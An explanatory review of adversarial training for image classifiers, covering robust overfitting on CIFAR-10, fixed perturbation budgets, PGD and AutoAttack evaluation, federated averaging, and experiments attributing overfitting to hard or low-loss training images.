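# Robust overfitting and the limits of adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget, in centralised and federated learning

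## Background: adversarial training, perturbation budgets and federated learning

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, resistant to small changes chosen to make it err. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered images. The alteration has a fixed maximum size, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Researchers have tested the method most often on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Late in training on this dataset, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The fixed budget is also a limitation, because a network trained against changes of one size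 may do much worse against larger ones. Both problems also occur in federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one shared model without pooling their data.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that a network gets wrong. In one demonstration, they made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then classified all of them as "ostrich".

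A change too small to see can have a large effect because an image contains many numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes each of n input values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the change, but the sum increases by about 0.96. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack.

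Most work on CIFAR-10 measures the size of a perturbation with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and sets the budget to ε = 8/255. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker with this budget may change every value in the image by up to 8 units, about 3% of the range. This choice is a well-established convention. RobustBench, the field's main public ranking of robust models, had 98 CIFAR-10 entries at this setting when *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on it, compared with 20 for its other CIFAR-10 budget, which limits the ℓ2 norm (the straight-line length of the whole change) to 0.5.

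### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by looking for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

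The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all images of the relevant kind, which nobody has. In practice the trainer replaces it with a sum over a finite training set:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The objective is restricted in two ways. It sums over only the training images, so the weights can fit those images without generalising to others, and this can cause robust overfitting. It also takes the maximum over only perturbations up to a fixed ε, so it does not reward robustness to larger ones, such as 9/255 or 16/255. The network can therefore be weak against perturbations beyond the training budget.

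The inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute at useful scale. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, here climbs the loss. It starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats this update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(t)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

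The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The clip performs the projection by setting any perturbation above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε.

Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Suppose the red value of a pixel is 100, so the budget allows anything from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive, the first two updates raise the value to 105 and then 107. The third would raise it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The next two steps each reach 110 and are projected back to 108. The other 3,071 values are also changing, and the gradient for this one may change sign. If the gradient turns negative at the sixth step, the value drops to 106. If it then turns positive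 at the seventh and remains so, the value returns to 108 and stays there through the tenth. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20 units and the permitted interval is only 16 wide, so the attack can reach either edge from any starting point. The result must also be a valid image, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255.

Once the attack has finished, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximiser. Most neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD is not exact, so the justification is partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss on training images fell steadily. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly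 eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

### CIFAR-10 and the measurement of robustness

*The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images.

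Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss perturbations that would cause errors. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

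A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues trained a single network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in several ways at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

More steps do not always solve the problem. Mądry and colleagues had argued that PGD comes close to the best that any attack using only gradients can do, because restarts from many random points ended at very similar losses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified cases where this does not hold. One cause is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. Another is cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally maximises. When a network assigns its answer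 a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions. Its robust accuracy under PGD then rises even though the network is no more robust.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the classifier's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on only the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.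 When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published classifiers, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

AutoAttack has since become the usual final check. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), for example, treats it as the main measure and keeps PGD with 20 and 100 steps as diagnostics. PGD remains common for tracking a network's robustness during training, because running all of AutoAttack after every pass over the data would take too much computation. A fall in robust accuracy is meaningful only if the attack stayed the same, since a network that scores 52% under ten-step PGD may be as robust as one that scores 49% under AutoAttack.

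### Federated averaging

In the training described so far, one computer (or one data centre) has access to all 50,000 images. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way to train when the data must stay where they are, for instance on people's phones. The participants are called clients. In each round a central server picks some or all of them and sends out the current weights. Each chosen client trains this copy on its own data for a few passes and returns the new weights, but never the data. The server then averages what it receives, giving more influence to clients with more data, and the average is the starting point of the next round:

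$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

In this formula, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of weights that client k returns, $n_k$ is the number of its training examples, and n is the total over the K clients taking part. If one client with 600 images returns 0.2 for some weight and another with 400 images returns 0.7, the new shared value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Averaging works here largely because all clients start each round from the same weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks can produce a useless network.

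How well federated learning works depends on how the data are distributed across clients. In an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, every client's data come from the same distribution. Experimenters create one by shuffling the training set and dividing it evenly among the clients. In a non-IID split the distributions differ, as they would among real users, because one person's photographs are not a random sample of all photographs. McMahan and colleagues created an extreme non-IID split of a set of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted set into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had examples of only two digits.

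Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, made the degree of difference between clients' data adjustable. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each and drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A single parameter, also written α but unrelated to the step size in PGD, controls how much the mixes differ. With a very large α, all clients have the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Two experiments described as "non-IID" can therefore differ greatly, since the term covers everything from mild imbalance to complete separation of classes.

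Federated adversarial training combines the two procedures: each client runs PGD against its own copy of the network and trains on the resulting images, and the server averages the network weights as before. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) write the centralised objective as a sum of the clients' objectives, weighted by the same $n_k/n$. The objective is therefore formally unchanged, but the optimisation differs because, between averages, each client computes its attacks against a network that has been adapting only to local data. The client's weights also move away from the shared ones, which is known as client drift.

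### Three quantities that measure different failures

Three differences between accuracies recur in research on both kinds of training, and papers do not always distinguish them. The figures below are invented. They assume that both networks were trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with the same attack throughout. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some point in training; in federated learning, it is the averaged model after a given round.

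| Network and checkpoint | Robust accuracy on training images, 8/255 | Robust accuracy on test images, 8/255 | Robust accuracy on test images, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best checkpoint | 60% | 52% | 24% |
| A, end of training | 90% | 44% | 19% |
| B, end of training (also its best) | 50% | 50% | 21% |

The train-test robust gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, at the same budget and checkpoint. For network A, it is 8 points at the best checkpoint and 46 at the end of training. The best-to-last drop is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the end of training, which for A is 52 − 44 = 8 points. A network can have a gap without a drop, as A did before its test accuracy began to fall. Robust overfitting in the strict sense requires a drop while training accuracy is still rising.

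The drop beyond the training budget is a single checkpoint's robust test accuracy at the training budget minus its robust test accuracy at a larger test budget, here 16/255. At the end of training, the drop is 25 points for network A and 29 for network B. Network B has no train-test gap and no best-to-last drop, so it does not overfit its training images by either measure, but it still loses more than half of its robust accuracy when the test budget is twice the training budget.

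Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Those 29 points should therefore not be attributed entirely to over-specialisation to 8/255. For this reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat robustness as a curve of accuracy against ε, and point out that the curves of two networks can cross. Accuracy collapses for every network once ε is large enough because, as Mądry and colleagues noted, an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

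A smaller drop also doesn't mean a better network. Network A loses 28 points beyond the budget at its best checkpoint and only 25 at the end, yet by the end it is worse at both budgets. The drop shrinks because accuracy falls more at the training budget than at the larger one. Separating the effect of the training budget from the effect of a stronger attack requires a second network of the same design, trained at 16/255. If that network kept 30% accuracy at 16/255 where B keeps 21%, the choice of training budget would account for nine points of B's drop, and the other twenty would remain even for a network trained for the larger attack.

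## Learning curves: how robust accuracy falls during training on CIFAR-10

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy or error against training time, usually counted in epochs, which are full passes over the training images. Rice and colleagues identified robust overfitting from such curves by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and testing the network under attack throughout training.

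### The main experiment

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with more channels per layer than usual, for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The network had 28 layers and a width factor of 10. They started the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

Rice and colleagues report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images continued to fall. Robust test accuracy therefore went from 56.8% at its best to 48.6% at the end, a drop of 8.2 points. The preprint and the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) give the same two error figures.

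Noise does not explain a drop of this size. The final figure is an average over the last five epochs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best figure is slightly too low because it is the lowest of many noisy measurements on the test set, but this adds only a fraction of a point to the drop. When Rice and colleagues checked this on a smaller network, the 18-layer PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen using 1,000 images held out from training had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

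In standard training, without attacks, long training rarely hurts test accuracy. Networks often reach zero error on the training images while test error levels off or keeps improving, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can. The adversarially trained network followed this pattern on unaltered images, where its test error fell from 13.9% at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy to 13.4% at the end. Over the same period, it became much worse on attacked test images, which natural accuracy alone would not have revealed.

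### Other datasets and the ℓ2 norm

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs like those of CIFAR-10, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (much larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They also trained and tested with perturbations limited in the ℓ2 norm. Figures below are percentages or percentage points. The last column compares natural error at the same two moments.

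| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise | Change in natural test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
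| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | +23.1 |

Robust error rose in every row, though on SVHN and CIFAR-10 it rose much less under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. The rise looks largest on ImageNet, but those rows are the weakest evidence, so in practice the argument rests mainly on the CIFAR and SVHN rows. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models instead of starting from scratch, and the resulting curves were so noisy that they smoothed them over ten-epoch windows. Robust error in the ℓ∞ run had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Natural error also got much worse, so only part of the loss is specific to attacked images. The paper also gives three different ℓ2 budgets for ImageNet: 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in its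 main text and 3 in its appendix.

### The rerun of TRADES

TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019) trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and penalises it when an attack changes its output. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which many researchers considered a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. The public code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate.

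Rice and colleagues ran the same code to the end of the 200-epoch schedule. Robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, but these two numbers probably come from different attacks. Rice and colleagues' own PGD attack was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code and gave an error of 45.0% at the best checkpoint. They list the final 50.6% beside that 45.0% in their full results, so the like-for-like rise is 5.6 points, not 6.5.

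Under the attack from the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES had come from comparing a TRADES network near its peak robust accuracy with a PGD-trained network well past its own.

Rice and colleagues trained two networks with TRADES, each on two schedules, and three of the four combinations clearly overfitted. The exception was the smaller network on TRADES's own 100-epoch schedule. They attribute this to the short schedule, which ends before the network has converged, and to the smaller network's limited capacity. A short run in which robust accuracy doesn't fall is therefore poor evidence that a method prevents robust overfitting.

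### Smoother learning-rate schedules

Because robust error turned upward so soon after the first cut, the abruptness of the cut was an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four smoother schedules:

- The multiple-decay schedule lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01, one every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs.
- The linear schedule held 0.1 for 100 epochs, moved down to 0.01 over the next 50 and stayed there.
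- The cosine schedule followed a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs.
- The cyclic schedule climbed from zero to 0.2 and came back down to zero, also over 200 epochs.

All four schedules produced smoother curves, but each led to robust overfitting, and none had a best checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a late decline, since its best checkpoint was near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

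Adjusting the abrupt schedule did not help much either. With PreActResNet-18, the standard settings gave a best robust error of 46.7%. Making the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave between 46.9% and 47.4%. Using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the cut gave 46.0%, and using 0.05 gave 49.3%. Robust error still rose after the best checkpoint in each of these runs.

Robust overfitting can begin without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, it began before the first cut, and under the ℓ2 norm it began after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting sets in when the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

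The curves show fairly well when robust accuracy falls, but they cannot identify the cause, because several things change at once when the learning rate drops. Updates become smaller, the network fits the attacked training images more closely, and the attacks themselves change because PGD computes them against the current weights. Separating these possible causes requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

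### Larger networks and double descent

According to classical statistics, a model with too many adjustable weights should overfit. But as a neural network grows, its test error often falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Researchers cite this pattern to explain why very large networks generalise well. They sometimes treat longer training as another way of making a model more complex, in which case test error that rises during training should eventually fall again if training continues.

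Rice and colleagues tested whether double descent could explain robust overfitting by training Wide ResNets of many widths. They found double descent in robust error as width increased. The second descent began at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. Beyond that point, wider networks had lower robust error both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training.

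Longer training raised robust error at every width. The error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% in the network with a width factor of 10, and from 41.8% to 48.8% in the largest network, which had a width factor of 20. Doubling the width lowered the final error by 2.6 points, but the wider network's error still rose by 7.0 points during training. Extra width and extra epochs are therefore not interchangeable ways of adding complexity here, and robust overfitting during training occurs alongside double descent in width. These experiments cannot exclude a second descent after far more epochs, but neither the 200-epoch curves nor the 500-epoch run shows signs of one.

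### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Ten-step PGD takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train with a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks disappears almost at once. Despite their similar names, catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting produce very different learning curves.

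Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came early in training, between epochs 19 and 21. By contrast, the main network of Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points over most of the second half of a 200-epoch run.

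The network in Pan's experiment had learned to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. Over 100 batches, its natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM's single step no longer pointed towards perturbations that cause errors, so the network was in effect training on almost harmless images.

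Rice and colleagues had already distinguished the two failures by how each can be detected. In catastrophic overfitting, the model fits a weak attack, and testing it with a stronger attack on the training images exposes the failure. Three-step PGD was too weak for this test in Pan's runs, where accuracy under it rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and can be detected only on images outside the training set.

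Robust overfitting can occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on the long schedule, a step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% by the end of training.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The decline is easy to reproduce. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, number of epochs and learning-rate cuts. Robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108, then fell 5.3 points to 42.5% by the last checkpoint. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, used a ResNet-18 and the same schedule with a weaker penalty on large weights. Their robust test accuracy also peaked and then declined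 while robust training accuracy rose, with the best checkpoint typically between epochs 100 and 120. The timing agrees closely with the 2020 result. The size of the drop is harder to compare across papers because networks and test attacks differ.

Many recent papers don't show the decline, because researchers now routinely keep the best checkpoint. For example, You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, saved the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a validation set and cited Rice and colleagues for the practice. Their plain PGD-trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 52.99% under ten-step PGD and 48.33% under AutoAttack. Such figures are measured at the network's peak, so they don't show how further training would have affected it.

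There is less evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, on CIFAR-10 and found that the features it relied on changed between the best and last checkpoints in the same way as in their convolutional network. This suggests that robust overfitting is not limited to convolutional networks, though a comparison of features is less direct evidence than an accuracy curve. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines when a transformer can fit its attacked training data without harming its performance on test data. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, which trained only one set of matrices in the final attention layer, robust test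 error fell as the number of training images grew. This result does not conflict with the DeiT-Ti comparison, because a network with so few trainable weights may behave differently from one trained in full.

It is also unsettled whether transformers resist catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports little sign of it in the transformer ViT-Small, trained with single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, which agrees with a 2024 finding that transformers are less prone to it. In the earlier *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), however, a variant of FGSM training designed to prevent the collapse still left a transformer with almost no accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) used single-step training on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 with two large transformers. CaiT-S36 trained unstably and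 overfitted, while Swin-Base trained steadily. Swin-Base restricts attention to local windows of the image, so a transformer's design may matter as much as whether the network is a transformer or convolutional.

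## Controlled experiments on the cause of robust overfitting

From 2021, several groups looked for the cause of robust overfitting by altering the labels, the choice of training images, the perturbations or the learning rate. Most trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255, so their baselines are similar. They agree that after the first learning-rate cut the network fits its training images in ways that do not carry over to test images, but they disagree about which images are responsible. Their results seem contradictory, since one group stopped the overfitting by removing images with a low loss and others by removing images that are hard to learn.

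### Memorised labels

A standard one-hot label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that fitting such labels requires the network to be too confident about some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat lies close to the network's boundary between cats and dogs, the worst perturbation within the budget may move it across, and an uncertain prediction would then be reasonable. To predict "cat" with full confidence, the network has to memorise that image.

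They first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images by training a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which it could fit only by memorising individual images. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images with TRADES but failed to converge with plain PGD training, although both methods reach almost 100% with the true labels.

The difference between TRADES and plain PGD training came from optimisation. TRADES includes a loss on unaltered images, so the network learned their random labels first and those of the attacked versions later. Plain PGD training has no such first stage, and its gradients changed abruptly from step to step. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started PGD training on unaltered images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones, it also converged, so limited capacity had not prevented the network from memorising the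 labels. Some simple measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights, also proved unreliable, because networks trained on random labels could score as less complex than networks trained on true labels.

Two observations connect memorisation with true labels, but neither shows that labels are the cause. Robust overfitting disappeared at small budgets, as expected if small perturbations rarely carry an image across a boundary, although the rival explanations also predict less overfitting at small budgets. Two networks trained from different random seeds also largely agreed on which training images had a high loss under attack, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones). Difficulty therefore depends more on the image than on the training run, but an image can be consistently difficult for reasons other than an overconfident label.

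Changing the labels is a more direct test. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises the network for departing from it. The best-to-last drop in robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 7.72 points to 0.96, and the best robust accuracy rose from 52.64% to 55.79%. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, left a drop of 4.80 points. Softening evidently works much better when it depends on the image, which fits the idea that one-hot labels are wrong for only some images. But temporal ensembling also discourages the network from changing its predictions quickly after the learning-rate cut, so this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the labels.

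### Images with a low loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, rejected the view that difficult, high-loss images cause robust overfitting. They compared training at perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. At small budgets, where robust overfitting did not occur, almost all training images had a low loss. At large budgets, losses varied widely, with many low and many high.

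They then fixed the budget at 8/255 and removed training images according to their loss under attack. The network still overfitted severely when they removed high-loss images, but did not overfit when they removed low-loss images. They removed low-loss images from the start of training but high-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep optimisation stable. This difference in timing probably does not explain the benefit of removing low-loss images, because a later experiment from the same group removed them at epoch 100 and again largely stopped the overfitting.

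An attacked image can count as "low loss" even when the network misclassifies it. In the remedy that Yu, Han and colleagues built on this result, the threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.5. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22%, and another class can have a higher probability. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

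Some of the images with a low loss after epoch 100 already had a low loss before the learning-rate cut, while others fell below the threshold only afterwards. Yu, Han and colleagues removed the two groups separately and found that the second caused most of the overfitting. They interpret this to mean that the network has become more robust, so the attacks on these images are now too weak for it to learn from. The finding also fits the memorisation account, since the images that the network starts to fit only after the cut are the ones it might be memorising.

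Discarding images shrinks the training set, so their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every image and raises the loss of the easy ones. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. PGD generates the attacked images as usual.
2. The trainer computes the loss of each one and leaves it alone if it is at least 1.5.
3. If the loss is lower, the trainer raises it, by one of two methods.
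4. The trainer averages the losses and updates the weights.

The first method, loss scaling, multiplies a low loss by the factor that brings it to 1.5. An image with a loss of 0.5 then has three times its normal influence on the update, which acts like a learning rate too large for the network to converge on that image. The second method shifts the network's weights to raise the loss of the low-loss images, then computes their loss at the shifted weights.

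With loss scaling, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD barely fell, from 56.90% at its best to 56.87% at the end. Under AutoAttack, however, the best checkpoint scored only 28.12%, against 47.99% for plain PGD training. Yu, Han and colleagues had expected a weakness of this kind and meant the method only as a test of the cause, but it is a poor test because a network with so little real robustness has less to lose. Weight perturbation is better evidence, since its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.70% and was still 50.32% at the end.

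When they reversed the intervention and lowered the loss of the low-loss images further, the overfitting remained and the network became less robust. Raising the threshold above 1.5 reduced the drop but also lowered robust accuracy, and training eventually collapsed.

### Images that are hard to learn

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, argue that hard images contribute to robust overfitting. They scored each image by the share of training epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, and called the images with the lowest scores low-quality. Many of these images look ambiguous even to people, but few are mislabelled. The ranking stayed much the same across random seeds, training methods and architectures.

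In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 training set was split into two class-balanced halves. Adversarial training on the better half produced almost no robust overfitting, while training on the worse half produced a great deal. In standard training, however, the worse half gave higher natural accuracy, so what counts as poor data depends on the kind of training.

Their removal experiment controlled for the amount of data by discarding equal numbers of images, either at random or starting with the lowest quality. When they removed the lowest-quality images first, robust overfitting vanished once they had discarded about 30% of the set in PGD training, or 50% in TRADES. After random removal it usually remained prominent, which rules out the size of the training set as the reason for the improvement. Discarding up to 40% of the images, lowest quality first, reduced the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack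 by less than one point.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern with a different score, the average loss of an attacked image over all epochs. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on only 10,000 images at a time. The easiest 10,000 caused no overfitting, a random 10,000 caused the usual overfitting, and training failed on the hardest 10,000.

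Liu and colleagues then trained on the full set and tracked the loss in ten groups of images ordered by difficulty. The easiest group's loss fell first. Late in training, the hard groups' losses fell fastest, and robust test error rose over the same period. When they enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images, adding harder ones still improved robustness, provided that training stopped early.

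The most detailed tests of memorisation come from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used a 28-layer Wide ResNet and scored each image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy under A³, a strong automated attack, from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Natural accuracy, however, fell from 87.19% to 84.70% without the hard images and barely changed without the easy ones.

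To test memorisation directly, Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and one without them, then attacked both on those images. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second 0%. With the 5,000 easiest images, a network that had never seen them still did well. The 0% is partly due to the selection, because the hardest images are by definition the ones that networks tend to get wrong. The contrast with 100% is more informative, because it shows that a network can fit these images almost perfectly when trained on them but learns nothing applicable to them from the rest of the training set.

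Two further experiments tested how hard images affect adversarial training. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images had 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while one trained on the 10,000 easiest had 39.56%. Without attacks, the two sets gave similar natural accuracies of 77.60% and 78.46%. Lee and colleagues also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and the curve of robust test accuracy stayed close to the baseline. When they gave random labels to the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust test accuracy declined throughout training.

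The random-label result complicates the account of Dong, Xu and colleagues. If one-hot labels harm robustness because they are slightly overconfident on hard images, completely wrong labels on those images should do more harm, but they did not. The true labels of the hardest images seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless settled on softening labels. Discarding hard images helped only up to about 20% of the training set, and the best share to discard depended on the perturbation budget, so they looked for a method without a sharp threshold. Their method records each image's difficulty during the first 90 epochs, then rescales it to a score s between 0 and 1. After that, it assigns the correct class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s, where λ is the probability chosen for the hardest image, and divides the remainder among the other classes. If λ were 0.6,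 an image of middling difficulty (s = 0.5) would have a label of 0.8 for its own class.

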